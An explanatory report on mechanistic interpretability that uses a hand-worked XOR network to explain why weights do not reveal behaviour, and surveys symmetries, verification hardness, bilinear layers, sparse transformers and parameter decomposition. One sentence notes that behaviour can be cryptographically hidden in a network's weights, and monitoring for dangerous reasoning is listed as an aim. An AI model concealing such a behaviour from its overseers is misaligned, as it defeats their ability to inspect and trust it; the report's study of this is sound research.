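# Abstractions of computations: why a neural network's weights do not show what it does, and how simplified descriptions might

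## What a trained network consists of, and two senses of knowing what it does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs suit some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any input, but for a network of useful size, nobody can tell how the output comes about by looking at the weights. An abstraction of a computation describes how the computation proceeds while leaving out most of the detail. For example, a few sentences of plain English can explain how a sorting program works without mentioning memory addresses. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, would like such descriptions of neural networks and a way to check that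 they are true.

### A network worked by hand

A network is built from units. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), defines a unit as something that multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or relu, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Training sets both the weights and the biases, and "weights" is often used loosely to mean both.

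Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden". The network's architecture is the number of layers and units and how they are connected. The layer-by-layer calculation from input to output is called the forward pass.

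Jurafsky and Martin walk through a network, taken from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, that is small enough to compute in the head. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network computes y = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1). Nine constants specify it: four weights of 1 leading into the hidden units, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. (The textbook also applies a relu to the output, which makes no difference on the inputs below.) For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit computes relu(1 + 1) = 2 and the second computes relu(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The outputs for the other three inputs are calculated the same way.

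| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the logical function exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold unit can compute XOR, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute it.

These nine constants produce XOR by counting ones, so this report calls the network the counting network. Both hidden units receive the sum x1 + x2, which for binary inputs is the number of ones. The first hidden unit passes that count on. The second stays at zero until the count reaches two, and the output weight of −2 then cancels the count. The table also shows how weights differ from activations, since the nine constants are the same in every row while h1 and h2 change with the input. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give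 identical activations, so nothing after the hidden layer depends on which input was the 1.

A textbook author chose these weights, but in practice weights come from training, which starts from small random values. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats these steps with the next example. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described an efficient way to calculate these effects in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by passing error signals backwards through the layers. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training got stuck before reaching a solution only twice.

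They also tried parity, the extension of XOR to more inputs, where the output should be 1 if the number of ones is odd. The hidden units learned to count the ones. One unit turned on if at least one input was 1, the next if at least two were, and so on. Their weights to the output alternated between positive and negative, so that the total came to 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. Training a four-input network produced a mirror image of this solution, which counted zeros instead of ones, after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible inputs. Rumelhart and his co-authors say they had not thought of solving parity by counting before the training procedure did it.

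### Short programs, long lists of numbers

With four inputs and four hidden units, people could still look at the result and work out the plan. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe a puzzle about larger networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects in photographs, and practitioners understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, millions of weights characterise the network. The researcher has every weight, knows every elementary operation, and can inspect any activation on any input, which amounts to a complete description. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or why a Go program prefers one move to another.

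The code has hardly grown since. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines of plain Python, with no outside libraries, that trains and runs a GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. Its demonstration model has 4,192 weights and trains in about a minute on a laptop. Commercial models have billions of weights and a good deal of engineering around them, but the core algorithm is the same. The program can be this short because almost everything the network ends up holding comes from the training data.

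Lillicrap and Kording were pessimistic about understanding what trained networks have learned. The understanding people have achieved so far seems to depend on compact descriptions. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and a person who knows them understands the strategy. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not at the time readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advised their readers, mainly neuroscientists, to study how networks and brains learn and to expect less from studying what they have learned.

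Lillicrap and Kording also considered whether there might be an "intermediate language" between code and weights that could describe how a trained network works. They set a strict standard for it, which was that a programmer should be able to use it to write a strong Go player directly, without training. They also doubted the favourite precedent, the physics of gases, in which temperature and pressure stand in for the positions and speeds of countless atoms. Their reason was that gas atoms are interchangeable, while each cell of a brain may differ from every other. This is a serious argument against a short description that could replace the whole network. It is much weaker against a lossy description that covers one behaviour or supports one kind of prediction, which Lillicrap and Kording allow could be useful. Interpretability researchers mostly look for these more limited descriptions.

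Since 2019 researchers have worked out parts of how some networks work, but the contrast between code and weights remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from several AI companies and universities, that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

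### Behaviour and mechanism

The question "What does this network do?" can be about the network's behaviour, meaning its input-output function, or its mechanism, meaning the sequence of internal steps that turns an input into an output. The y column of the table above completely describes the counting network's behaviour on binary inputs, but a reader could not tell from that column alone that the network counts anything.

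Other networks behave the same way but work differently. Rumelhart and his co-authors drew one by hand with a single hidden unit, which turns on only when both inputs are on and then keeps the output off. When they trained a network of the same shape, it reached a different solution after 558 sweeps through the four inputs. Its hidden unit turns on when neither input is on and switches the output off, and direct connections from the inputs switch the output off when both are on. Apart from rounding, these two networks and the network that counts give the same outputs for all four inputs, so no test confined to those inputs and outputs could tell them apart. The exact mechanism determines the behaviour, because carrying out its steps produces the output, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

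The same is true of more recent networks. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the architecture of present-day language models) trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal up into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and they could not have identified the method from the network's answers alone.

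A second distinction is between running a network and understanding it. Anybody with the nine constants and a pocket calculator can run the counting network and fill in the table correctly without noticing that the network counts. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

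Running a copy of the network predicts its output perfectly, but only for one input at a time. With four possible inputs, four runs cover every case. With photographs or pages of text, nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the interesting questions are often about inputs that have not turned up yet. Someone who knows that both hidden units of the counting network receive only the sum x1 + x2 can conclude that swapping the inputs never changes the output for any two real numbers, which no finite number of runs could establish. The same person can also see where the label "XOR" stops applying. For example, the input (3, 0) gives 3 − 2·2 = −1, which is not a truth value.

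It is sometimes possible to learn part of what a network does from its weights, without running it. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude, given pasted weights and a description of the inputs and actions, usually named the right Atari game for three of four small game-playing networks, though this is much less than describing how a network plays.

### Interventions, features and circuits

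Input-output tests leave the mechanism open, so researchers also intervene on the network's internal state. In an intervention, the researcher sets an activation to a chosen value during a forward pass, lets the rest of the calculation run, and observes the output. For example, if the counting network is run on (1, 1) and h2 is forced from 1 to 0, the output becomes 2. Someone who understood the mechanism would expect this, because h2 supplies the correction that cancels the count, and without it the network outputs the bare count. The XOR table lists only inputs and outputs, so it does not cover this case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes mechanistic work in general as proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and intervening to test those predictions.

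The internal variables are usually called features, though the term is used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several incompatible meanings and finds that in all of them a feature is some internal unit of the model on which one can intervene. In practice, a feature is a part of the internal state that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input. Sometimes that part is a single unit, such as h1, which is the number of ones. Often it is a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many activations. Even in the counting network, the combination h1 − h2 takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1 down the rows of the table, so it registers whether at least one input is on, which neither hidden unit does by itself.

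A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph (its units and connections) that is said to account for one particular behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the aim is to find the smallest such part. In the counting network, the path through h1 is a circuit for inputs with at most one 1, because h2 stays at zero for all of them, but it gives the wrong answer on (1, 1). Researchers have found, for example, a circuit in language models that identifies the indirect object of a clause, such as the person to whom somebody gives something.

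"Mechanistic interpretability" is the current term for explaining a network's behaviour by what goes on inside it, though such work is older than the term. Barez and colleagues trace it back to studies in the 1980s of how networks spread a concept over many units. They follow it through the discovery, in the 2010s, that early layers of image networks respond to edges and that single units in text-processing networks track quotation marks or line length. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) defines the term to require a succinct explanation. This requirement matters because a full printout of the weights and activations would, in one sense, explain every output, but the reader would still have the problem Lillicrap and Kording started with. Sharkey and colleagues list practical aims such as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal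 mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

An explanation shorter than the network has to leave things out, so somebody must say which things it may omit. In early 2023 the alignment researcher Erik Jenner made this the central problem of *Research agenda*. He described understanding networks as a search for abstractions of computations, which are partial descriptions of the algorithm that a network or any other program carries out, with the irrelevant details removed. He compared this to understanding the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People start by asking what its main modules are and how they interact, not by reading the source code from top to bottom. Jenner did not insist that a human be able to read the resulting description, because a simplified computation might also serve an automatic check. He had a plan and a provisional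 formal definition, based on a computation's memory states and single steps, but no theorems or experiments yet. The counting network already has an abstraction in his informal sense: "add up the inputs, then answer 1 if the total is one and 0 otherwise." On binary inputs, this follows what the network does from the first step to the last without mentioning two hidden units or a −2.

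## Why people cannot read behaviour off the weights

A network's weights and architecture together determine its output for every possible input, but people still cannot tell what the network does by looking at its weights. Jenner's *Research agenda* gives two reasons: weights are in a form that is hard for people to think about, and there are usually far too many of them. According to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, some simple-looking questions about a network are hard to answer even with a computer. Jenner concluded that people will probably have to simplify networks to reason about them.

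### A weight means nothing by itself

Suppose someone multiplies the incoming weights and bias of the counting network's second hidden unit by 4. The unit's activation becomes four times as large, because relu(4z) = 4·relu(z). They then multiply its outgoing weight by 1/4, changing it from −2 to −½, which restores the network's original output. Finally, they swap the order of the two hidden units.

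| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, h1 | relu(x1 + x2) | relu(4·x1 + 4·x2 − 4) |
| Second hidden unit, h2 | relu(x1 + x2 − 1) | relu(x1 + x2) |
| Output, y | h1 − 2·h2 | −½·h1 + h2 |
| The nine constants in order | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 | 4, 4, 1, 1, −4, 0, −½, 1, 0 |

Six of the nine constants differ between the two networks, yet both networks give the same output for every pair of real numbers. A reader who assumed that large weights are important would get a different impression from each column.

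Mathematicians call such changes symmetries of the weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. Reordering is a symmetry of any layer whose units all use the same activation function, and a layer of 64 units has about 10^89 possible orders. Rescaling is a symmetry for relu, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that it is not one for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. In a tanh network, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A reader of such a network therefore cannot rely even on a weight's sign.

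A transformer's weights can be changed in even more ways without changing what the network does. Transformers move information between words with components called attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for one word and a list called a key for another, and the product of the two determines how strongly the first word draws on the second. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key weights. Only the combination of query and key matters, so the individual numbers in a query have no fixed meaning. Some ways of encoding word positions limit which matrices can be used.

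Symmetries alone would be a minor obstacle. For a ReLU network, researchers could scale each unit's incoming weights to a standard length and sort the units by a fixed rule, so that copies differing only by reordering and rescaling would look the same. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) presents a method that can often recover a network's weights, up to reordering and rescaling, from its outputs alone. But this yields only the weights, which interpretability researchers already have when they start.

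The larger problem is that a weight's effect depends on the other weights. In the original counting network, the −2 has its intended effect only in combination with the bias of −1. If the bias were 0, the output would be minus the count. A weight's effect also depends on the inputs. If the network only receives inputs with x1 = x2, incoming weights of 5 and −3 have the same effect as 1 and 1, since both pairs give twice the common value. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which any change to the first layer's weights in directions where the data never vary leaves the output on those data unchanged. A reader who does not know how the inputs vary therefore cannot tell which parts of the weights matter.

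Individual units are often no easier to interpret than individual weights. Sharkey and colleagues report that many units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of features, and that neuroscientists have found the same in brains. The outgoing weights of such a unit serve several purposes, and which one applies on a given input depends on the activity of other units. A feature can also be spread across several units. In the original counting network, the combination h1 − h2 registered something that neither unit registered alone. Examining a large network one unit at a time would miss such features.

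### The same network as a decision tree

The format of the weights is only part of the problem, so translating them into something easier to read would not fully solve it. A decision tree, for example, is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, and people can follow a small one without any training. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that every network built from piecewise linear activation functions, such as relu, has a decision tree that computes exactly the same function.

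The construction works because a relu unit is always either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, contributing zero. Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The tree therefore tests whether each unit is on, one at a time, starting with the first layer. Each test for a later layer is also a test on the original inputs, because the earlier answers determine how that layer's sums depend on them. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the formula for that combination of on and off units.

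The counting network can be written as a decision tree that first tests whether x1 + x2 is greater than 0. If it isn't, the output is 0. If it is, the tree tests whether x1 + x2 is greater than 1. The output is then 2 − (x1 + x2) if the sum is greater than 1, and x1 + x2 otherwise. Two units allow four combinations of on and off, but a sum cannot exceed 1 without exceeding 0, so one combination never occurs and the tree has three leaves. The tree is arguably easier to read than the network's nine constants, because it shows that the output rises as the sum goes from 0 to 1 and falls after that.

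Aytekin's conclusion that neural networks are interpretable by design, and should no longer be regarded as black boxes, does not follow for networks of useful size, because each additional unit can double the number of leaves. A small first layer of 64 units allows 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion. Removing the impossible combinations helps if there are few inputs, and Aytekin cut one toy tree from 16 leaves to 5 this way. With two inputs, 64 units divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions, so almost all combinations are impossible. But every combination can occur when there are 64 or more inputs, and photographs have many thousands.

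The tree is so much larger than the network because it must write out the same weights in each branch, whereas the network reuses them. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. A single path is shorter, but a person could check every step of the path that one photograph takes and still not know why the network answered "cat". Each test on the path compares a weighted sum of every colour value in the photograph with a threshold. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that means 150,528 numbers per test, and the path needs up to one test for each unit.

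Jenner mentions the same equivalence to argue that size is a separate problem from format and would probably affect any system that does well on complicated tasks. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect this. Much of what a capable system knows is particular facts that don't follow from general principles. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such facts about each. A network that matches them has to store this information somewhere, and changing the notation would not remove it.

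This argument limits how short a complete description can be, but it does not rule out short descriptions of parts of the network. A network might store 30,000 facts in 30,000 different ways, or it might store them all using one method that takes a paragraph to explain. In the second case, a reader could understand how the network recalls facts without knowing any of them.

### Questions that are hard even for a computer

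Size and format make weights hard for people to read, but computers also face limits on what they can find out about programs. The best-known limit is Rice's theorem, published in 1953. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, such as printing 0 on every input, then no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a second program that ignores its input, runs P, and prints 0 once P stops. This second program prints 0 on every input if and only if P stops. An algorithm that could determine whether a program prints 0 on every input could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

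Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a fixed, finite network. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, including those that run forever, whereas a forward pass always ends after a known number of steps. For relu networks, a method that always gives an answer exists at least for questions that consist of linear inequalities, such as whether any input with both values between 0 and 1 makes the output exceed 5. Sälzer and Lange (2022) explain in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that fixing which units are on and off turns such a question into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. There are finitely many combinations, so a computer can try them all.

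It may have to try a great many. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the question is NP-complete. This means it belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for the whole family. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is hard by building logic puzzles out of relus. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the three conditions, then 1 − relu(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one condition holds and 0 when none does. The value of "C is false" is 1 − C. A network that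 adds up this formula over n clauses outputs n exactly when every clause holds, so some input makes the output reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A further set of relus deals with inputs between 0 and 1. The network's weights are easy to read because they directly encode the clauses, but a solver may still need a very long time to determine whether the output ever reaches n.

Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. But if the number of relus stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the problem.

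NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless computer scientists are badly mistaken, no method is fast for every network, but trained networks may be much easier to check than the worst ones of their size, because training does not aim to produce hard cases. Katz and colleagues themselves provided evidence for this when they tested their verification program on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 relus, which allows about 10^90 combinations of on and off. The program still proved several properties, for example that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. It put off considering whether each relu was on or off for as long as possible, and could ignore many of them altogether. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the method as exponential in the worst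 case and promising in practice.

Katz and colleagues also wanted to prove that small changes to an input never change the output much, anywhere in the input space, but they managed this only for small networks. Even a network with 300 relus is tiny compared with language models. Faster computers also would not remove the need to state the property mathematically before verifying it. The distance to another aircraft can go into an inequality, but nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" that way. Jenner did not expect formal verification to work for the properties of networks that matter most for alignment.

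Complexity theory thus gives a reason not to expect a general shortcut for working out a network's behaviour from its weights, but it does not establish how hard this is for any particular trained network. The problem is harder if someone has deliberately concealed a behaviour, since cryptographic constructions can hide it even from a person who has all of the network's weights.

### Whether every reader needs a simplification

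People may be unable to read behaviour off the weights because of their own limits. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording allowed that people might never understand a network trained on a complex task, while a more capable artificial reader could. That possibility is now less remote, given Claude's partial success with the weights of small Atari-playing networks. Such a reader might take in millions of weights at once and not need a simplified description.

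This objection somewhat weakens the format premise, because a format that is hard for people to read may suit a machine well. It also weakens the size premise, since a machine can keep track of far more than a person can. It does not affect the hardness premise, which holds for any reader that computes. Machines also use simplification, and Jenner gives automated theorem proving and software checking as examples.

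If a machine reads the network and reports its findings to people, the report must be short enough for them to follow. The simplification then happens in the report instead of during the reading, and people will want some way to check that the report is true. If the machine acts on its findings without reporting them, for example by blocking a suspicious output, nobody needs a readable description. Jenner's conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form, that people need simplified descriptions to understand large networks themselves. For automatic uses, simplification may save a great deal of work without being strictly necessary.

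A comment under *Research agenda* questions whether format should be treated as a separate problem. The commenter complains that people talk about human understanding as if it were magic, and suggests that how understandable something is may depend on little more than its complexity and whether there are shortcuts for predicting what it will do. People find some notations easier than others, but they can learn new ones, and linear algebra or category theory would look alien to a hunter-gatherer.

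If the commenter is right, the case for simplification gets stronger, because only reducing the complexity would help. But a student can learn the notation of linear algebra because a symbol means the same thing on every page, and weights have no such fixed meanings. A −2 that cancels a count in one network may do something unrelated in the next, and rescaling can turn it into −½ without changing what the network does. The format problem is therefore more than a lack of practice. Jenner thought that his framework suited the problem of size better than that of format, and suggested that it might be best to treat format separately.

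Jenner's comparison with the Linux kernel shows what simplification can achieve and what it relies on. The kernel is much too long for anyone to read in full, but people understand it well enough to repair it. A programmer who wants to know how it saves a file can read the file system code and treat each call to the memory manager as "get some memory", without reading how the memory manager works. This is possible because the kernel's developers deliberately divided it into modules, gave the pieces meaningful names and limited how one piece can affect another.

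A trained network is already divided into units, attention heads and layers, but these make poor modules. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, like units, respond to several unrelated things, and that some features in language models may extend over multiple layers. They also report that experiments in which researchers edited single layers suggest a whole layer is too coarse a module. So the kernel is good evidence that people can understand a system they could never read in full if it has good modules, but it isn't evidence that trained networks have them. Researchers can search a finished network for better pieces, such as circuits, but this is laborious. They can also try to get more readable weights, either by training networks in which most weights are zero or by splitting trained weights into simpler components.

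## Attempts to make the weights themselves readable

People have long been able to read some weights. In a network that takes photographs as input, a first-layer unit typically takes its input from a small patch of the picture and has one weight for each colour channel of each pixel. Anyone can print these weights as a small picture, and in trained networks many of the pictures show an edge at some angle or a blob of colour. These weights are readable because they multiply pixel values, whose meaning is already known. The weights of a fifth-layer unit multiply the activations of the fourth layer, so a printout of them means little until somebody has worked out what the fourth layer responds to.

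Most researchers have therefore studied activations, which they record over a large set of inputs and search for features. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) warns that the results may depend on the chosen inputs and may not hold for unusual ones. The weights are the same for every input, so a method that could read them directly would avoid this problem. It would also be evidence against the claim that the format of weights makes them unreadable to people. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) attributes the format problem to the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. The methods below all rule out some of these equivalent settings.

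### Layers that multiply instead of switching on and off

A relu makes weights hard to analyse because whether it is on depends on the input. A bilinear layer has no relu. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. For example, a single bilinear unit can compute XOR on binary inputs:

y = (x1 − x2)·(x1 − x2) = x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2²

Every output of a bilinear layer is a formula of this kind, with one fixed coefficient for each pair of inputs. Multiplying the first sum by 4 and the second by 1/4 changes the weights but not the coefficients. Reordering the units also leaves the coefficients unchanged.

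In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) analysed these coefficients with eigendecomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra. It rewrites the formula for an output as a sum of squares, λ1·(v1·x)² + λ2·(v2·x)² + …, where each v is a direction in the inputs and each λ sets how much that direction contributes. For the XOR unit, the direction (1, −1)/√2 has λ = 2 and the direction (1, 1)/√2 has λ = 0. The output therefore depends only on the difference between the inputs, so a reader can tell without running the unit that it compares its inputs, unlike the counting network. Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable directions accounted for much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models.

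The method needs a network with bilinear layers. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed language models mostly use layers with an additional nonlinear step, so anyone who wants bilinear ones has to train a model from scratch. The loss in quality may be small, since *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that transformers built entirely from bilinear parts do about as well as standard ones on language tasks.

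Deep networks are harder to read. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the formula, so ten layers can produce products of 1,024 inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* notes that the full table of coefficients can be impractical to write out for a deep network, although a computer can store it layer by layer. A person who reads one layer at a time still has to find out what that layer's inputs stand for.

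### Training with almost all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

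With so few connections, a network can hardly spread one feature over many units. Sparsity also rules out many of the rewritings that make ordinary weights ambiguous. In an ordinary network, one can often mix a layer's activations and undo the mixing in the next layer, but in a sparse network this would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They attached a switch to every node, meaning every unit and every number that a layer or attention head reads or writes. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training text. For each task, an automatic procedure then adjusted the switches to keep the error low with as few nodes left on as possible.

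The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predict text equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, and this severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer contains one unit that is active for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

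Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on inputs outside the original task is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

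Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

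They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment on a different feature had a weaker effect. The sparse model may thus serve as a readable stand-in for a dense one, but two experiments are limited evidence.

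Single weights can be meaningful in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether one can explain a weight by the inputs on which it matters. This worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models and for far fewer in dense ones. So it is roughly right that a weight in an ordinary network means nothing by itself, but training a network to be sparse can change that.

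### Splitting trained weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network as it is and rewrites its weights as a sum of components. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed that the components should add up to the original weights, that the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible.

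"Need" takes some care to define, as the counting network shows. The four weights into its hidden units can be split into a piece A, which carries the sum x1 + x2 to the first hidden unit, and a piece B, which carries the same sum to the second. On the input (0, 1), the second hidden unit is off, so B can shrink by any amount without changing the output. On (1, 1), the correct output is 0, and removing both pieces leaves it at 0. Yet the network uses both, because removing only A changes the output to −2 and removing only B changes it to 2. A component is therefore unneeded only if shrinking it by any amount, in any combination with the other unneeded components, leaves the output unchanged.

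Braun and colleagues' original method was impractical because every component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix computes one weighted sum of its inputs, and each of its outputs is a fixed multiple of that sum. In the terms of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), it reads one direction and writes another. Pieces A and B together form such a matrix, since both read x1 + x2.

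For each component and input, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g, from 0 for a component that can shrink freely to 1 for one that must stay intact. The procedure multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, runs the network with these altered weights, and compares the output with the original. It then adjusts the components and the predictions to reduce a total loss:

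loss = faithfulness + β1·reconstruction + β2·layerwise reconstruction + β3·importance

The faithfulness term measures how far the components are from adding up to the original weights. The reconstruction term measures how much the random shrinking changes the output, and its layerwise version does the same with one layer altered at a time. The importance term adds up the values of g, each raised to a fixed power. Without it, the procedure could score perfectly by marking every component as important on every input. The β's are constants that set the balance between the terms. In the counting network, the importance term is smaller when A and B are kept together, because the combined piece is needed on three of the four inputs, while the separate pieces are needed four times in total.

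Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that stores more features than it has units and one that spreads its features over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms, even in two networks that had been too difficult for the earlier version.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version of the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The researchers did not decompose the tables that convert between words and activations, which left about 28 million weights. Besides shrinking components at random, the new version searches for the combination of shrinkages that does the most damage. It also penalises components needed for many inputs, to discourage one component from doing several jobs. The final decomposition used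 about 10,000 components, of which 205 on average were needed at each position in a text.

Many of the components have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The researchers also found a pair of components that direct attention to the preceding words. Because this pair is spread over several attention heads, a study of one head at a time could easily miss it. When the researchers varied the number of components allowed, from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the number in use reflects something about the network and not just the researchers' choice.

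The reconstruction is much less impressive. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71, and the full set of components had an error of 2.72. Using only the components marked as important on each input raised the error to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. When a short search looked for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded components, those it found changed the output moderately, but those found by a search of 160 steps destroyed it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable. Still, the strict definition of "unneeded" does not hold for this decomposition, which describes the model only approximately.

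### Language models as readers

These methods change the weights or rewrite them for a human reader, but a language model might be able to read the weights as they are. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported several such results for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, and *Same Fix, Different Weights* summarises them. Without tools, Astra named the games that four small networks had learned to play. Another network drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled, and Astra repaired the network in one reply by editing 3.5 per cent of its 171,664 weights. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had included people's earlier experiments.

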